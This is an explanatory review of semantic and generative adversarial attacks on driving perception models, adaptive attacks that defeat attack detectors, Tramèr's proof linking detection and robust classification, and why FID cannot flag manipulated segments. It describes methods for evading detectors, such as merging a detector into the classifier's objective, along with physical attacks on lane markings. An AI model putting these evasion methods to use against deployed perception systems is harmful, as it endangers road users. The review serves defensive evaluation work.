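# Detecting generated and semantically manipulated scene segments in the input of perception models

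## Semantic and generative attacks on perception models

A perception model is a neural network that turns data from a camera or another sensor into a form a machine can act on, such as a label for the whole image, boxes around objects, a class for every pixel (a segmentation) or a map. An adversarial attack is an input designed to make such a model make a mistake. For years, most research on these attacks dealt with faint noise laid over a photograph. Image generators have since made it practical to attack a model with a scene that looks ordinary but contains, for example, an added shadow across the road or a parked car where no car stood. The part of the scene the attacker generated or altered is the manipulated segment, and a defender would like to flag it before anything acts on the model's output.

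In an automated car, perception models process camera images, and a planner uses their output to choose the car's path and speed. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) identifies two perception tasks on which safe driving depends. The first, object detection and tracking, locates moving objects such as vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, estimates their speed and heading, and follows each one from frame to frame. The second, map construction, draws fixed features such as lane dividers, road boundaries and crossings as lines seen from above. The planner may route the car across a road boundary that is missing from the map, and the car may brake or swerve unnecessarily if the map includes a boundary that does not exist.

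### Four kinds of attack on one street scene

One frame from such a camera might show a two-lane street in low sun, a row of parked cars, and a pedestrian about to step onto a crossing. The attacker wants to remove the pedestrian from the model's output.

A pixel-bounded attack changes each pixel value slightly, keeping the change below a fixed size ε, per pixel or in total, so that the frame looks the same as before. A patch attack puts an arbitrary pattern into one small region of the frame, such as a printed sheet on the side of a parked van. The pattern can be garish because the attack limits its area, not its contrast.

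A semantic attack changes the content or conditions of the scene, for example by extending a building's shadow over the crossing, making the asphalt wet, or adding a car beside the pedestrian. Thousands of pixels change by too much to fit within a small ε, yet the result could be an ordinary street scene. In a generative attack, a generative model produces the image or a region of it, and the attacker searches the outputs for one on which the perception model errs. The two categories overlap because "semantic" describes what changes and "generative" describes how the attacker produces the change. The shadow on the crossing, for example, could come from an image generator, a photo editor, or a physical board that blocks the sun.

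Defenses against pixel noise gave attackers a reason to try other methods. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke et al., 2025) explains that image preprocessing can smooth small changes away, adversarial training (training the model on attacked images) makes them less effective, and for some models a mathematical proof guarantees that no change up to a given size ε will fool them. These defenses were not designed for semantic changes, such as making a road look wet.

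### Searching a generator for a mistake

A generator turns a list of numbers, the latent code, into an image. Its developers trained it on many photographs, so most codes yield a plausible picture. The attacker generates a picture from some code, runs the perception model on it, shifts the code in the direction that increases the model's error, and repeats. An attacker with white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the model, can compute that direction exactly. A black-box attacker lacks this knowledge and must rely on the model's outputs or on a substitute model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also classifies attacks on a trained model's input by how much the attacker knows about the model.

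*Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) describes the generator as restricting the search to realistic images. In a pixel-bounded attack, the bound ε keeps the image so close to a known photograph that the right answer cannot have changed. A generative attack relies on the generator instead, so how inconspicuous the attack is depends on how good the generator is.

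Generation by itself does little harm to perception models. *SceneCrafter* (2025), which presents a system for editing driving scenes, describes a test of existing segmentation and detection models on real and generated street images, without any retraining. The segmentation model behaved much the same on both, and the detector rarely missed an object in the generated ones. A generated scene becomes an attack when someone searches for one that makes a model fail. Editing tools are advancing for legitimate reasons, mostly to supply test data. *HorizonWeaver* (Soroco, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that edits driving photographs from written instructions, either one object at a time or the whole scene, and a collection of 255,000 images in 13 categories of edit.

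### From generated digits to diffusion models

*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) defines the idea formally. Let O be the set of images that people find realistic, o(x) the label that people give to image x, and f(x) the classifier's label. An adversarial example of the older kind is an image x in O within ε of some test image x′, with f(x′) = o(x′) = o(x) ≠ f(x). An unrestricted adversarial example is any x in O with o(x) ≠ f(x). This definition includes every example of the older kind, so a defence that covers only those does not protect against the rest.

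To find such images, Song and colleagues used white-box access to the target classifier and searched for generator inputs whose image it got wrong, while a second classifier, trained along with the generator, still gave the intended label. An image counted as a success if a majority of paid annotators saw the intended digit in it. Against two certified classifiers of handwritten digits, 86.6% and 88.8% of the generated images succeeded. The certificates guaranteed that attacks changing pixels by up to 0.1 (on a scale of 0 to 1) would succeed at most 35.0% and 5.8% of the time. They note that this did not break the certificates, which did not cover such images. Adversarial training did no better as a defense, and the attack succeeded 84% to 91% of the time on handwritten digits, house numbers and faces.

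When annotators saw a generated digit paired with a real image, they picked out the generated one 76.8% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. They picked out digits altered by pixel changes 92.9% of the time when the changes were large enough to reach a similar success rate on the same classifier. The images were small, the tasks were easy and later types of generator are far better, so these numbers are not evidence about a present-day driving model, though the definition still applies.

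Poursaeed and colleagues objected that a small change to Song's latent code could greatly alter the image and even make it unrealistic. They used generators with finer controls and extended the attack to segmentation and object detection. For segmentation, the generator produces a scene from a label map. The attack alters the scene but keeps the map fixed, so the correct label for every pixel is known in advance. *Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models* (2020) applied Song's definition to the opposite error, in which generated objects trigger false detections.

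A second line of work started from a real photograph and edited one attribute of it. *SemanticAdv* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) did this mainly with faces. A generator made an edit, such as changing the hair colour or adding glasses. The attack then blended the generator's internal features for the original and edited pictures until a face-verification network accepted the result as a chosen other person. With white-box access and an ordinary threshold, this worked nearly every time. Against the commercial service Face++, with no access to its internals and no trial queries, it worked in 67.7% of cases at a threshold where the service wrongly matches one pair in a thousand. On another service, AliYun, the rate was 36.5%.

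The attack by Qiu and colleagues had a success rate of 0.08% when the attackers could set only a single number, how far to move from the old attribute to the new one. The rate rose to about 100% when they could set a separate blending weight for every position and channel of the features. So the fine adjustments misled the network, not the blonde hair itself, and a detector may be able to find traces of those adjustments even where the edit looks innocent. The evidence for street scenes is thin, with only two examples against a segmentation model. In one, a car inserted into the scene makes the model miss a pedestrian, and in the other, the model labels a cyclist as a pedestrian. These examples show that such attacks can work, but not how often.

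Most current attacks use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from an image in small steps. These models can generate an image from pure noise or alter a partly noised photograph. An attacker may change the latent code of a real photograph before the model renders it again, or steer the rendering itself. *ScoreAdv* (2025) does the latter, using the target model's gradient at each step to move the image towards the wrong label. In *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, a survey mainly about language models, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) count eighteen papers on diffusion attacks against image classifiers and call that literature mature. Wang and colleagues have applied the method to road maps, adding shadows and wet surfaces.

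Papers on semantic and generative attacks often assert that people cannot notice the change. Fazlija and colleagues tested this with 346 participants, using three attacks that recolour an image and three that use diffusion, all aimed at an adversarially trained classifier of everyday photographs. Participants rated images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), and an attack counted as imperceptible if its images scored within 0.2 of real ones. None of the six attacks met this criterion. The one that came closest, a diffusion attack, averaged −0.52 against 0.59 for the real images in the same session, and it misled the classifier in only 8% of attempts. The attack with the highest success rate, 92%, was a recolouring that participants spotted most easily, with an average rating of −1.69.

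This result is less conclusive because the participants knew to look for modifications, unlike people watching a road, and because a robust classifier probably forces attackers to make coarser changes than a standard one would. Still, the idea that the generator yields only plausible images is an assumption that needs to be tested for each attack.

### Two meanings of "semantic"

So far, "semantic" has described meaningful changes to the input scene. Some papers use the word for changes to the output instead. In *Semantically Stealthy Adversarial Attacks against Segmentation Models*, Chen, Wang and Crandall (2021) note that most attacks on segmentation corrupt the label map so badly that anyone can spot them. Their attack produces a false but plausible label map in which a pedestrian vanishes into the surroundings, appears where there is none, or moves to another place. To make a pedestrian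 vanish, the attack targets the label that the model ranked second at each pixel, often that of the wall or pavement behind the person.

These attacks add faint, meaningless noise that changes each pixel value by at most 10 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. A second network, trained with white-box access to the target model, computes the noise for each photograph. On Cityscapes, a standard set of street images, the vanishing attack gave 74.7% of the targeted pixels the false label, while 91.4% of the other pixels kept theirs. About a quarter of the person therefore remained in the typical vanishing attack, and the published examples show leftover fragments. Inserting a false pedestrian worked on 91.3% of the targeted pixels, and moving one worked on 67.7%.

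The two meanings are independent, which affects where a defender should look. When a noisy input produces a plausible label map, the map contains little or nothing odd, but the noise is still present in the pixels. A wet road may leave nothing suspicious in the pixels but produce a label map in which a lane runs into a wall. Attacks are hardest to detect when both the scene and the error are plausible, as with the car that hides a pedestrian. From here on, "semantic attack" refers only to the input.

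### Altered files and altered streets

A digital attack changes the image data after the sensor has recorded the scene. The attacker needs access to the file or data stream, but can then control every pixel. A physical attack changes the street itself, which the camera then records accurately. Wang and colleagues list physical attacks such as printed patches on the road that disturbed automated lane centring, projected light, and irregular lane markings that researchers at Tencent used to mislead Tesla's Autopilot.

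This difference determines which defences can work. A digital signature on the camera's output exposes any later edit, but a photograph of a painted road carries a valid signature because the photograph is genuine. The photograph also lacks the statistical traces that a generator leaves in pixels, even if the attacker used a generator to design the pattern. However, a physical attacker has much less control, because paint has limited colours, the light changes, and the pattern has to keep working as the car approaches and the viewing angle changes. Success rates on edited files are therefore a poor guide to success rates on the road.

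### What a defence delivers, and how to measure it

Defences aim to provide detection, localisation or recovery. Detection determines whether an image contains an attack. Localisation marks the manipulated segment, pixel by pixel or with a box. Recovery restores the correct output, for example by returning a missing pedestrian to the segmentation. A car that has only detection can slow down or hand control to the driver. With localisation it can rely on another sensor for the affected part of the view, and with recovery it can drive on. Recovery does not require detection. Purification, for instance, re-renders every input through a generative model before the perception model processes it, whether or not the input contains an attack.

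The first number to check for a detector is its false-positive rate, the share of clean inputs it flags. A detector that flags 20 of 1,000 clean frames has a rate of 2%. At ten frames a second, an hour of driving yields 36,000 frames, so this detector would raise about 720 false alarms. If an attacker tampers with ten frames in that hour and the detector catches nine, those nine real alarms are hard to pick out from the false ones.

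A detection rate is informative only alongside a false-positive rate. Qiu and colleagues ran their face images through a detector that relies on facial attributes. It flagged 10% of the clean images and 8% of the attacked ones, which is slightly worse than flagging at random. The attackers had not tailored their images to this detector. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack to pass it, is harder to detect.

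Most detectors output a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the detector raises an alarm. Suppose three attacked frames score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four clean frames score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Threshold | Attacked frames flagged | Clean frames flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 4 |
| 0.5 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.35 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 4 |

The ROC curve plots the share of attacked frames flagged against the share of clean frames flagged, over all thresholds. The area under it, the AUC, equals the chance that a random attacked frame scores higher than a random clean one. Three attacked frames and four clean ones make 12 pairs here. The attacked frame at 0.9 scores higher than all four clean frames, and those at 0.6 and 0.4 each score higher than three, so the AUC is 10/12, or 0.83. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average. But the AUC averages over thresholds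 that no car could use. At a threshold that raises no false alarms, this detector catches only one of the three attacks.

Segmentation and localisation need a measure of overlap. The intersection over union (IoU) of a class is the number of pixels with that label in both the output and the ground truth, divided by the number with it in at least one of them. The mIoU is the mean IoU over all classes. For example, suppose an image has 90 pixels of road and 10 of pedestrian. If the model labels all the road correctly but labels 4 of the pedestrian pixels as road, the IoU is 6/10 = 0.60 for the pedestrian and 90/94 = 0.96 for the road, so the mIoU is 0.78. If it labels all 10 pedestrian pixels as road, the IoUs are 0 and 90/100 = 0.90, and the mIoU drops to 0.45, although 90% of the pixels are still correct.

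For a vanishing attack, the score of the targeted class is more informative than the mean score across classes. The loss is obvious in a mean over two classes, but with twenty classes, a fall in the pedestrian score from 0.60 to 0 lowers the mean by only about 0.03, which is easy to mistake for ordinary variation between models.

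## The adaptive attacker, and why detection is nearly as hard as classification

A detector that catches nearly every attack may catch none once attackers learn how it works. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) distinguishes three attackers by what they know. The zero-knowledge attacker attacks the perception model without knowing that a detector exists. The perfect-knowledge attacker has the parameters of both the perception model and the detector and tries to mislead both. The limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but must train a substitute detector to practise on. Carlini and Wagner expect any defence to stop the zero-knowledge attacker, so doing so is only weak evidence that a detector works.

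To mislead both networks, the attacker needs one image that satisfies two conditions at once. Against a classifier alone, Carlini and Wagner look for the image x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′)

The term ‖x′ − x‖² keeps x′ close to the original image x. The loss ℓ falls as the classifier gets closer to assigning the attacker's label, and c balances the two terms. To include a detector, the attacker merges it with the classifier into a single classifier that has an extra class, "attack". The ordinary classes keep their scores. The score for "attack" is the largest ordinary score multiplied by D(x) + 1, where D(x) is positive when the detector raises an alarm. If the largest ordinary score is positive, "attack" becomes the top class when there is an alarm, and the ordinary label stays on top when there isn't. So if a search on the merged classifier finds an image that gets the attacker's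 label, that image misleads the original classifier and passes the detector.

An adaptive test must also set fair limits on how much the attacker may change the input and how long the attacker may search. Halmosi and Jelasity (2023), in *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, attacked models trained on Cityscapes street images, using many iterations and several kinds of attack, some aimed at the network's internal features. They found that models presented as robust in earlier work were not. In one example, they made an undefended model mislabel 99% of the pixels by changing each pixel value by at most 0.0011 on a scale of 0 to 1, which is less than a third of one brightness step in an ordinary image file.

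A semantic attack has no such per-pixel limit, so its budget must be defined another way. One option is to require that people rate the altered scenes as real. All six attacks in the study by Fazlija and colleagues failed that test.

### Ten detectors, tested again

Carlini and Wagner re-tested ten detectors on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. One detector was a classifier retrained with an extra class for attacked images. It caught 98.5% of attacked digits when the attack was not designed to evade it. When Carlini and Wagner ran the same attack on the retrained classifier, the attack succeeded every time. The average change to the image rose only from 2.05 to 2.26 in L2 distance (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes). An attacker who had only a substitute for the classifier, trained on different data, still succeeded 98% of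 the time.

Another detector was a small network that took the activations of the classifier's inner layers as input. It caught 99% of simple attacks on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner tested this design against a stronger attack that was not designed to evade the detector, and the best version they could train caught 81% while flagging 28% of clean images. At ten frames a second, that would mean nearly three false alarms every second. The adaptive attack defeated the detector completely, with changes that were 34% larger but still invisible.

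The detector that held up best used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. The defender runs the network about 30 times on one image and raises an alarm if the outputs vary too much. This caught 95% of attacks on CIFAR-10 that were not designed to evade it. Carlini and Wagner first tried the merged classifier described above, and the detector still caught 60% of attacks. They traced the failure to their own search, because the measure of variation ranged over such different magnitudes that no value of c balanced it against the other terms. They then drew several fixed versions of the network, each with different parts switched off, and searched for an image that fooled all of them. This succeeded 98% of the time. The change to the image had to be about five times larger than without the defence, but people still could not see it.

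One detector appeared to work because of a quirk of the data. It looked for unusual values in the directions along which images normally vary least. In the digit set, these directions lie mostly in the border pixels, which are almost always exactly black in clean images and slightly brighter after an attack. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between clean and attacked images.

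All this evidence comes from small images and pixel noise, so the rates do not apply to street scenes. The attack method still applies, because an attacker who can compute a detector's score can include that score when searching for changes to the image. A semantic or generative attacker also has more ways to change the image than one limited to faint noise.

### Adaptive tests that were too weak

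By 2020, almost every new defence came with an adaptive test by its own authors. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen such defences from leading conferences, including some detectors, and weakened all of them. They used only known techniques, which suggests that the original testers had the tools they needed but didn't use them carefully enough.

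One of the thirteen adds random noise to an image and compares the class scores before and after. Its designers assumed that noise disturbs an attacked image more than a clean one, and they reported catching 71.4% of attacks that changed each pixel by up to 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Standard attacks are easy to spot this way because some stop just past the boundary between two labels, where a little noise changes the label back, and others continue until the model is abnormally confident. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for a change that gave the attacked image the same scores as a clean image of another class. Detection dropped to 17%. When they also averaged the search over the random noise, it dropped to 0%, lower than the rate at which the detector flags clean images.

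In a second case, a small flaw in a careful test made a defence look stronger than it was. The defence trains one detector per class on attacked images, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to withstand attack. The designers' own adaptive attack wasted much of the permitted change by raising the scores of all the wrong classes' detectors, although only the detector for the predicted class decides whether an image passes. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted one class at a time. At a false-positive rate of 5%, this reduced accuracy under attack from 30% to 11% in one version of the defence and from 55% to 37% in another.

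They advise testers to attack the whole defence as one function where possible, and to check that a better score on the attacker's objective always means a stronger attack. They consider it a warning sign if an adaptive attack does no better than one that ignores the defence. They also conclude that this work can't be automated, because no single strategy broke all thirteen defences. How much a failed adaptive attack reveals about a defence therefore depends on the effort put into the attack.

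Some recent papers still test too few adaptive attacks. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) presents a detector that looks for suspicious patterns in a series of queries. It reports that one existing adaptive attack evaded the detector only by adding a lot of noise, and argues without testing that any other adaptive attack would have to do the same.

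Detectors of generated images have a similar weakness. Some pass an image through an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds it, and use the rebuilding error to judge whether a generator made the image. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that small pixel changes sharply reduce detection, even when the attacker uses an autoencoder that the defender does not. The experiments used relatively few images, and the attack may not work on detectors that are trained classifiers.

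In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) used the scores of four standard detectors to attack them on three sets of small photographs. With thresholds that flag about 5% of clean images, 97% to 100% of the successful attacks evaded detection. The AUC ranged from under 0.01 to 0.37, below the 0.5 expected from random scoring, so the detectors usually scored attacked images as more normal than clean ones.

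Their own detector, a second network called the verifier, did better. It starts as a copy of the classifier and learns to recover the original label from attacks designed to mislead both networks. It flags an image if it gives the classifier's label too little probability. When attacks could change each pixel by at most 8/255, the kind of limit used in training, between 51% and 58% of adaptive attacks got past it. When the limit was on total change instead, about 95% did so on two of the three sets. In one comparison, the share rose from 54% to almost 100% without the training on attacks. Most of the protection therefore came from training the verifier to classify attacked images correctly, which is the task that detection was supposed to avoid.

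### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves a general link between the two tasks. His detector either gives an image a label or rejects it. It is robust on a clean image x up to distance ε if two things hold:

- it gives x the correct label;
- it either rejects each image within ε of x or gives it the same correct label.

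The condition on x rules out a detector that rejects everything. A classifier cannot reject, so to be robust it must correctly label every image within its distance of x. Robust accuracy is the share of clean images on which the model is robust.

The theorem states that any detector with a given robust accuracy at distance ε can be turned into a classifier with at least the same robust accuracy at distance ε/2. The classifier runs the detector on an image x̂, which an attacker may have altered. If the detector gives a label, the classifier outputs it. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts and outputs the label the detector gives that image. If there is none, the classifier guesses.

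To see why this works, take a clean image x on which the detector is robust up to ε, and let the attacker move it to x̂, at most ε/2 away. If the detector accepts x̂, the label is correct, because x̂ lies within ε of x. If it rejects x̂, the search must find something, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. The search might come across a different image x′ first. By the triangle inequality, which says that a detour is never shorter than the direct route,

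d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The detector accepted x′, and x′ lies within ε of x, so its label is correct too.

Tramèr compares this with error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits 000 for "no" and 111 for "yes". If two flipped bits turn 000 into 110, the receiver can tell that the message is damaged because 110 is not a codeword. But the nearest codeword is 111, so a receiver who tried to correct the message would read "yes". The receiver can correct only one flipped bit, half as many as it can detect. Clean images correspond to codewords, and searching for an accepted image corresponds to finding the nearest codeword.

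The converse builds a detector for distance ε from a classifier that is robust at ε/2. The detector takes the classifier's label for x̂ and searches within ε/2 of x̂ for any image with a different label. If it finds one, it rejects x̂. Suppose it nevertheless accepted an x̂ with the wrong label, up to ε away from x. Then every image within ε/2 of x̂ would have that wrong label, including the image halfway between x and x̂. But the halfway image lies within ε/2 of x, where the classifier is right, so this cannot happen. (The argument needs a halfway image, which exists for the usual pixel distances but not for every possible measure of distance.)

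Unlike the original theorem, the converse lowers accuracy on clean images to the classifier's robust accuracy, because the new detector also rejects clean images near a boundary between labels. Both constructions need a search that is impractical for a neural network, although a certified classifier can approximate the search in the converse.

### Fourteen published claims

Suppose a paper reports a detector with 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. By the theorem, there is then a classifier with 90% robust accuracy against changes of up to 4/255. When Tramèr wrote, the best known classifier trained without extra data reached about 79% at 4/255. The detector result would therefore imply an advance of about 11 percentage points in robust classification, though the paper would probably not mention this.

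The implied classifier would be extremely slow, and slow classifiers might be much more robust than fast ones, in which case the detector's claim would be unremarkable. Tramèr concedes that nobody has ruled this out, but he replies that nobody knows how to gain robustness from slow computation either, and that the bottleneck seems to be data. Adversarial training already reaches 100% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 training images, and the difficulty is with new images. His construction uses the detector unchanged and needs no further data. The theorem is proven, but using it to judge whether a particular detector's claim is plausible depends on this view of what limits robustness.

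Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors. Where a paper did not report robust accuracy, he calculated a lower bound by subtracting the false-positive rate, the share of attacks missed and the classifier's ordinary error rate from 100%. For one detector, these rates were 20%, 19% and 5%, implying robust accuracy of at least 56% at an L2 distance of 4. The best classifier he knew of reached 10% at a distance of 2.

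For 12 of the 14, the implied classifier was far better than any known one. The table gives five of his comparisons for per-pixel limits. ImageNet is a large collection of everyday photographs.

| Images | Detector's distance ε | Robust accuracy implied at ε/2 | Best known classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10 | 26/255 | at least 80% | 44% |
| ImageNet | 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |
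| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| ImageNet | 2/255 | at least 30% | 55% |

The last two rows show the detectors that passed the check. The one at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 is the noise test that Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced to 0% detection. A claim that passes the check may therefore still be wrong, although failing it is a reason for suspicion.

Most of the 14 papers had tested only fixed attacks that ignored the detector. Tramèr treats their results as estimates of the worst case, which is harsh on papers that made no claim about adaptive attackers. Their figures may be accurate for the attacks they ran, but they cannot support a general claim of robustness. One paper that did test an adaptive attack set an implausibly large limit on how much the attack could change the image. For handwritten digits, the limit exceeded the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit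 of another class, so the attack could replace a 3 with an 8. A detector that still performed well under that limit can only have faced a weak attack.

Certified models allow a cleaner comparison because their figures are proven. One certified classifier reached 39% on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255, close to what the factor of two predicts.

### Latent codes, patches and a second sensor

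The proof that turns a detector into a classifier works for any metric (a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality and a few other basic rules), so it covers a generative attack that limits how far the latent code may move. Running the generator and then the detector gives a detector for codes, which the theorem turns into a classifier for codes that is robust to moves half as long as the detector handles. This requires the correct label to stay the same throughout the permitted range, which is false if a small move adds a car. Using the classifier on a photograph would also require finding a code that reproduces it. The plausibility check is harder to apply too, because Tramèr's comparisons cover only pixel distances and don't identify the best known classifier for latent distances.

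The theorem does not cover patch attacks, because their usual measure, the size of the one region the attacker changes, violates the triangle inequality. If one small patch turns image A into image B, and another on the opposite side turns B into C, then A and C differ in two places that no single small patch covers. The number of changed pixels anywhere in the image would be a metric, but a detector built for patches has no guarantee against scattered changes.

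The theorem halves the attack distance ε, so it does not apply directly to attacks with no stated distance, such as the unrestricted adversarial examples of Song and colleagues. That does not make a claim to detect all unrestricted examples more believable, because they include pixel-bounded ones, and the theorem applies to those. The theorem does not cover narrower claims, such as detecting generated shadows, and only adaptive testing can show whether those are true.

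The theorem also counts every misleading image within the distance, even one that no attacker could find. A digital signature typically signs a short summary of the file. There are far more possible images than summaries, so some altered images almost certainly share the original's summary and would pass, but signatures are secure because such images are hard to find. The theorem therefore gives no reason to doubt that signatures can expose edited files.

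A detector may also receive data from a second sensor, such as lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The theorem still holds if each input is a pair of camera image and lidar reading, but the implied classifier then receives the lidar reading too. Suppose the attacker can alter only the image. A classifier that recognised pedestrians from lidar alone would be unaffected, so high robust accuracy is no longer implausible for the classifier or the detector. The detector's rate should then be compared with that of the best classifier that uses both sensors, rather than with the 79% achieved from images alone. A second model that processes the same camera image adds no such independent evidence, and Halmosi and Jelasity note that an attacker can mislead several models or tasks at once.

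## Why FID cannot flag a manipulated segment

*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) to compare image generators, and it is the standard measure of how realistic generated images look. A low FID means that a set of generated images resembles a set of real ones. A defender cannot turn FID into a detector by comparing incoming frames with a stock of clean ones and raising an alarm when the distance grows. This approach fails for several independent reasons, most of which would remain even if FID measured realism perfectly.

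### How FID works

FID relies on Inception-v3, a network that learned to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. The network's last pooling layer, just before it chooses a class, describes each image by 2,048 numbers called features. Heusel and colleagues calculated these features for the real training images and for 50,000 generated ones. For each set they took the mean of every feature and the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies across the images and how each pair of features varies together. If m1 and S1 are the means and covariance matrix of the real images, and m2 and S2 those of the generated images, then

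FID = |m1 − m2|² + Tr(S1 + S2 − 2(S1S2)^(1/2))

The first term is the squared distance between the average feature vectors of the two image sets. The second compares how the two sets vary (Tr stands for the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries). If the features are uncorrelated, it is the sum of (σ1 − σ2)² over all features, where σ1 and σ2 are a feature's standard deviations in the two sets. A generator that produces only near-copies of one typical street might match the means, but its images would vary too little, making the second term large.

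The formula comes from treating the features as Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution fully determined by its means and covariances. The distance between two distributions is then the smallest average squared distance that points must move to turn one into the other. With a single feature, shifting and stretching the first distribution achieves this minimum by moving each point x to m2 + (σ2/σ1)(x − m1). The average squared move is (m1 − m2)² + (σ1 − σ2)², which is the FID for one feature. Real features are not exactly Gaussian, so *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) describes FID as a convenient stand-in for the distance between the actual distributions.

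### One image has no covariance

A car has to assess the current frame, but FID compares sets of images, unlike realism scores designed for single images. A single image has no covariance, because covariance describes variation across images. If S2 is set to zero for an image with features x, FID becomes |m1 − x|² + Tr(S1), which is the squared distance between x and the average features of real images, plus a constant. The lowest possible score, Tr(S1), would go to an artificial image whose features were all exactly average. Real images would score twice that on average, because their mean squared distance from the average is also Tr(S1).

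Collecting a few hundred frames first doesn't solve the problem. *MIND* (2026) points out that with 2,048 images or fewer, the estimated covariance matrix has zero variance in some directions, which is why evaluations usually use 10,000 or 50,000 images. At ten frames a second, collecting that many takes 17 to 83 minutes of driving for one FID value.

FID also depends on the number of images. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) reports that FID estimates are strongly biased even with 10,000 images, and that no unbiased estimator exists. Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, compared real images with other real images, where the true distance is zero. With 512 ImageNet photographs in each set, the FID was 58.6. On CIFAR-10 it was 24.3 with 2,000 images per set and 1.99 with 25,000. An alarm threshold chosen for one number of frames would therefore be wrong for another.

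### Rare attacks vanish in the set

Suppose there is only one feature, and it is normally distributed with variance 1. Its mean is 0 in real images and 2 in manipulated images. If every incoming image is manipulated, the FID is (0 − 2)² + (1 − 1)² = 4. If only 1% are, the mean of the incoming set is 0.02 and its variance is 1 + 0.01 × 0.99 × 2² = 1.0396, so its standard deviation is about 1.0196. The FID is then 0.02² + 0.0196², or about 0.0008.

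| Share of images manipulated | Mean | Standard deviation | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 1.323 | 0.35 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 1.166 | 0.07 |
| 1% | 0.02 | 1.020 | 0.0008 |

When the share of manipulated segments is small, the mean and the standard deviation both shift roughly in proportion to it. FID squares both shifts, so a tenfold drop in the share cuts the FID about a hundredfold.

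Chance differences between clean frames easily produce an FID above 0.0008. Even if the defender knew the real distribution exactly, sets of 1,000 clean, independent frames would have an average FID of about 0.0015. In an hour of driving with ten manipulated frames out of 36,000, the attack would add about 0.0000006 to the FID, and chance would add about 0.00004.

Heusel and colleagues tested FID on mixed sets by replacing photographs of celebrities' faces with ImageNet photographs. The FID rose steadily as they replaced more, but the smallest share they replaced was 25%. This is sensible for testing a measure of generators, whose faults tend to show in many of their images, but an attacker may need to manipulate only a few frames.

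FID can also rise without any attack. *CADMA* (2026) notes that FID combines image quality and variety in one number, so the cause of a change is unclear. For example, frames from a drive through a long tunnel would vary less than the defender's clean images, which would raise the FID.

### Pooling dilutes a small region

Inception normally takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, so software for calculating FID first resizes each frame. A Cityscapes frame is 2,048 by 1,024 pixels. A pedestrian 40 pixels wide and 100 high takes up 0.2% of the frame and shrinks to about 6 by 29 pixels after resizing.

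Just before the last pooling layer, the network has an 8 by 8 grid of positions, each with 2,048 features. That layer averages each feature over the 64 positions. If a manipulated segment changes a feature by 2 at only one position, the average changes by 2/64, or about 0.03. In the one-feature example, with the same variation among clean images, if every image contained the segment, the FID would be about 0.001 instead of 4. If only 1% of the images contained it, the FID would be about 0.0000001. These figures are only illustrative, because each position depends on a large part of the image and a segment usually affects several positions.

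The distance also depends more on some parts of an image than others. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) includes heatmaps of the regions that most influence it. In photographs of faces, these regions were mostly outside the face. In bedrooms, the distance depended mainly on a single object, the one that matched Inception's top prediction among its 1,000 ImageNet classes. The heatmaps did not include street scenes, but a shadow on a crossing matches no obvious ImageNet class, so it might have little influence.

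Heusel and colleagues showed that FID rises when five black rectangles cover parts of each image. Even the smallest rectangle was a quarter of the image's size, so the result does not extend to one small segment that blends into the street.

### A realistic image can still be harmful

FID measures whether images resemble real ones. Its formula does not include the perception model, so FID cannot measure whether the model labels the images correctly. In an early attack on segmentation, a low FID served as evidence that the attack had worked.

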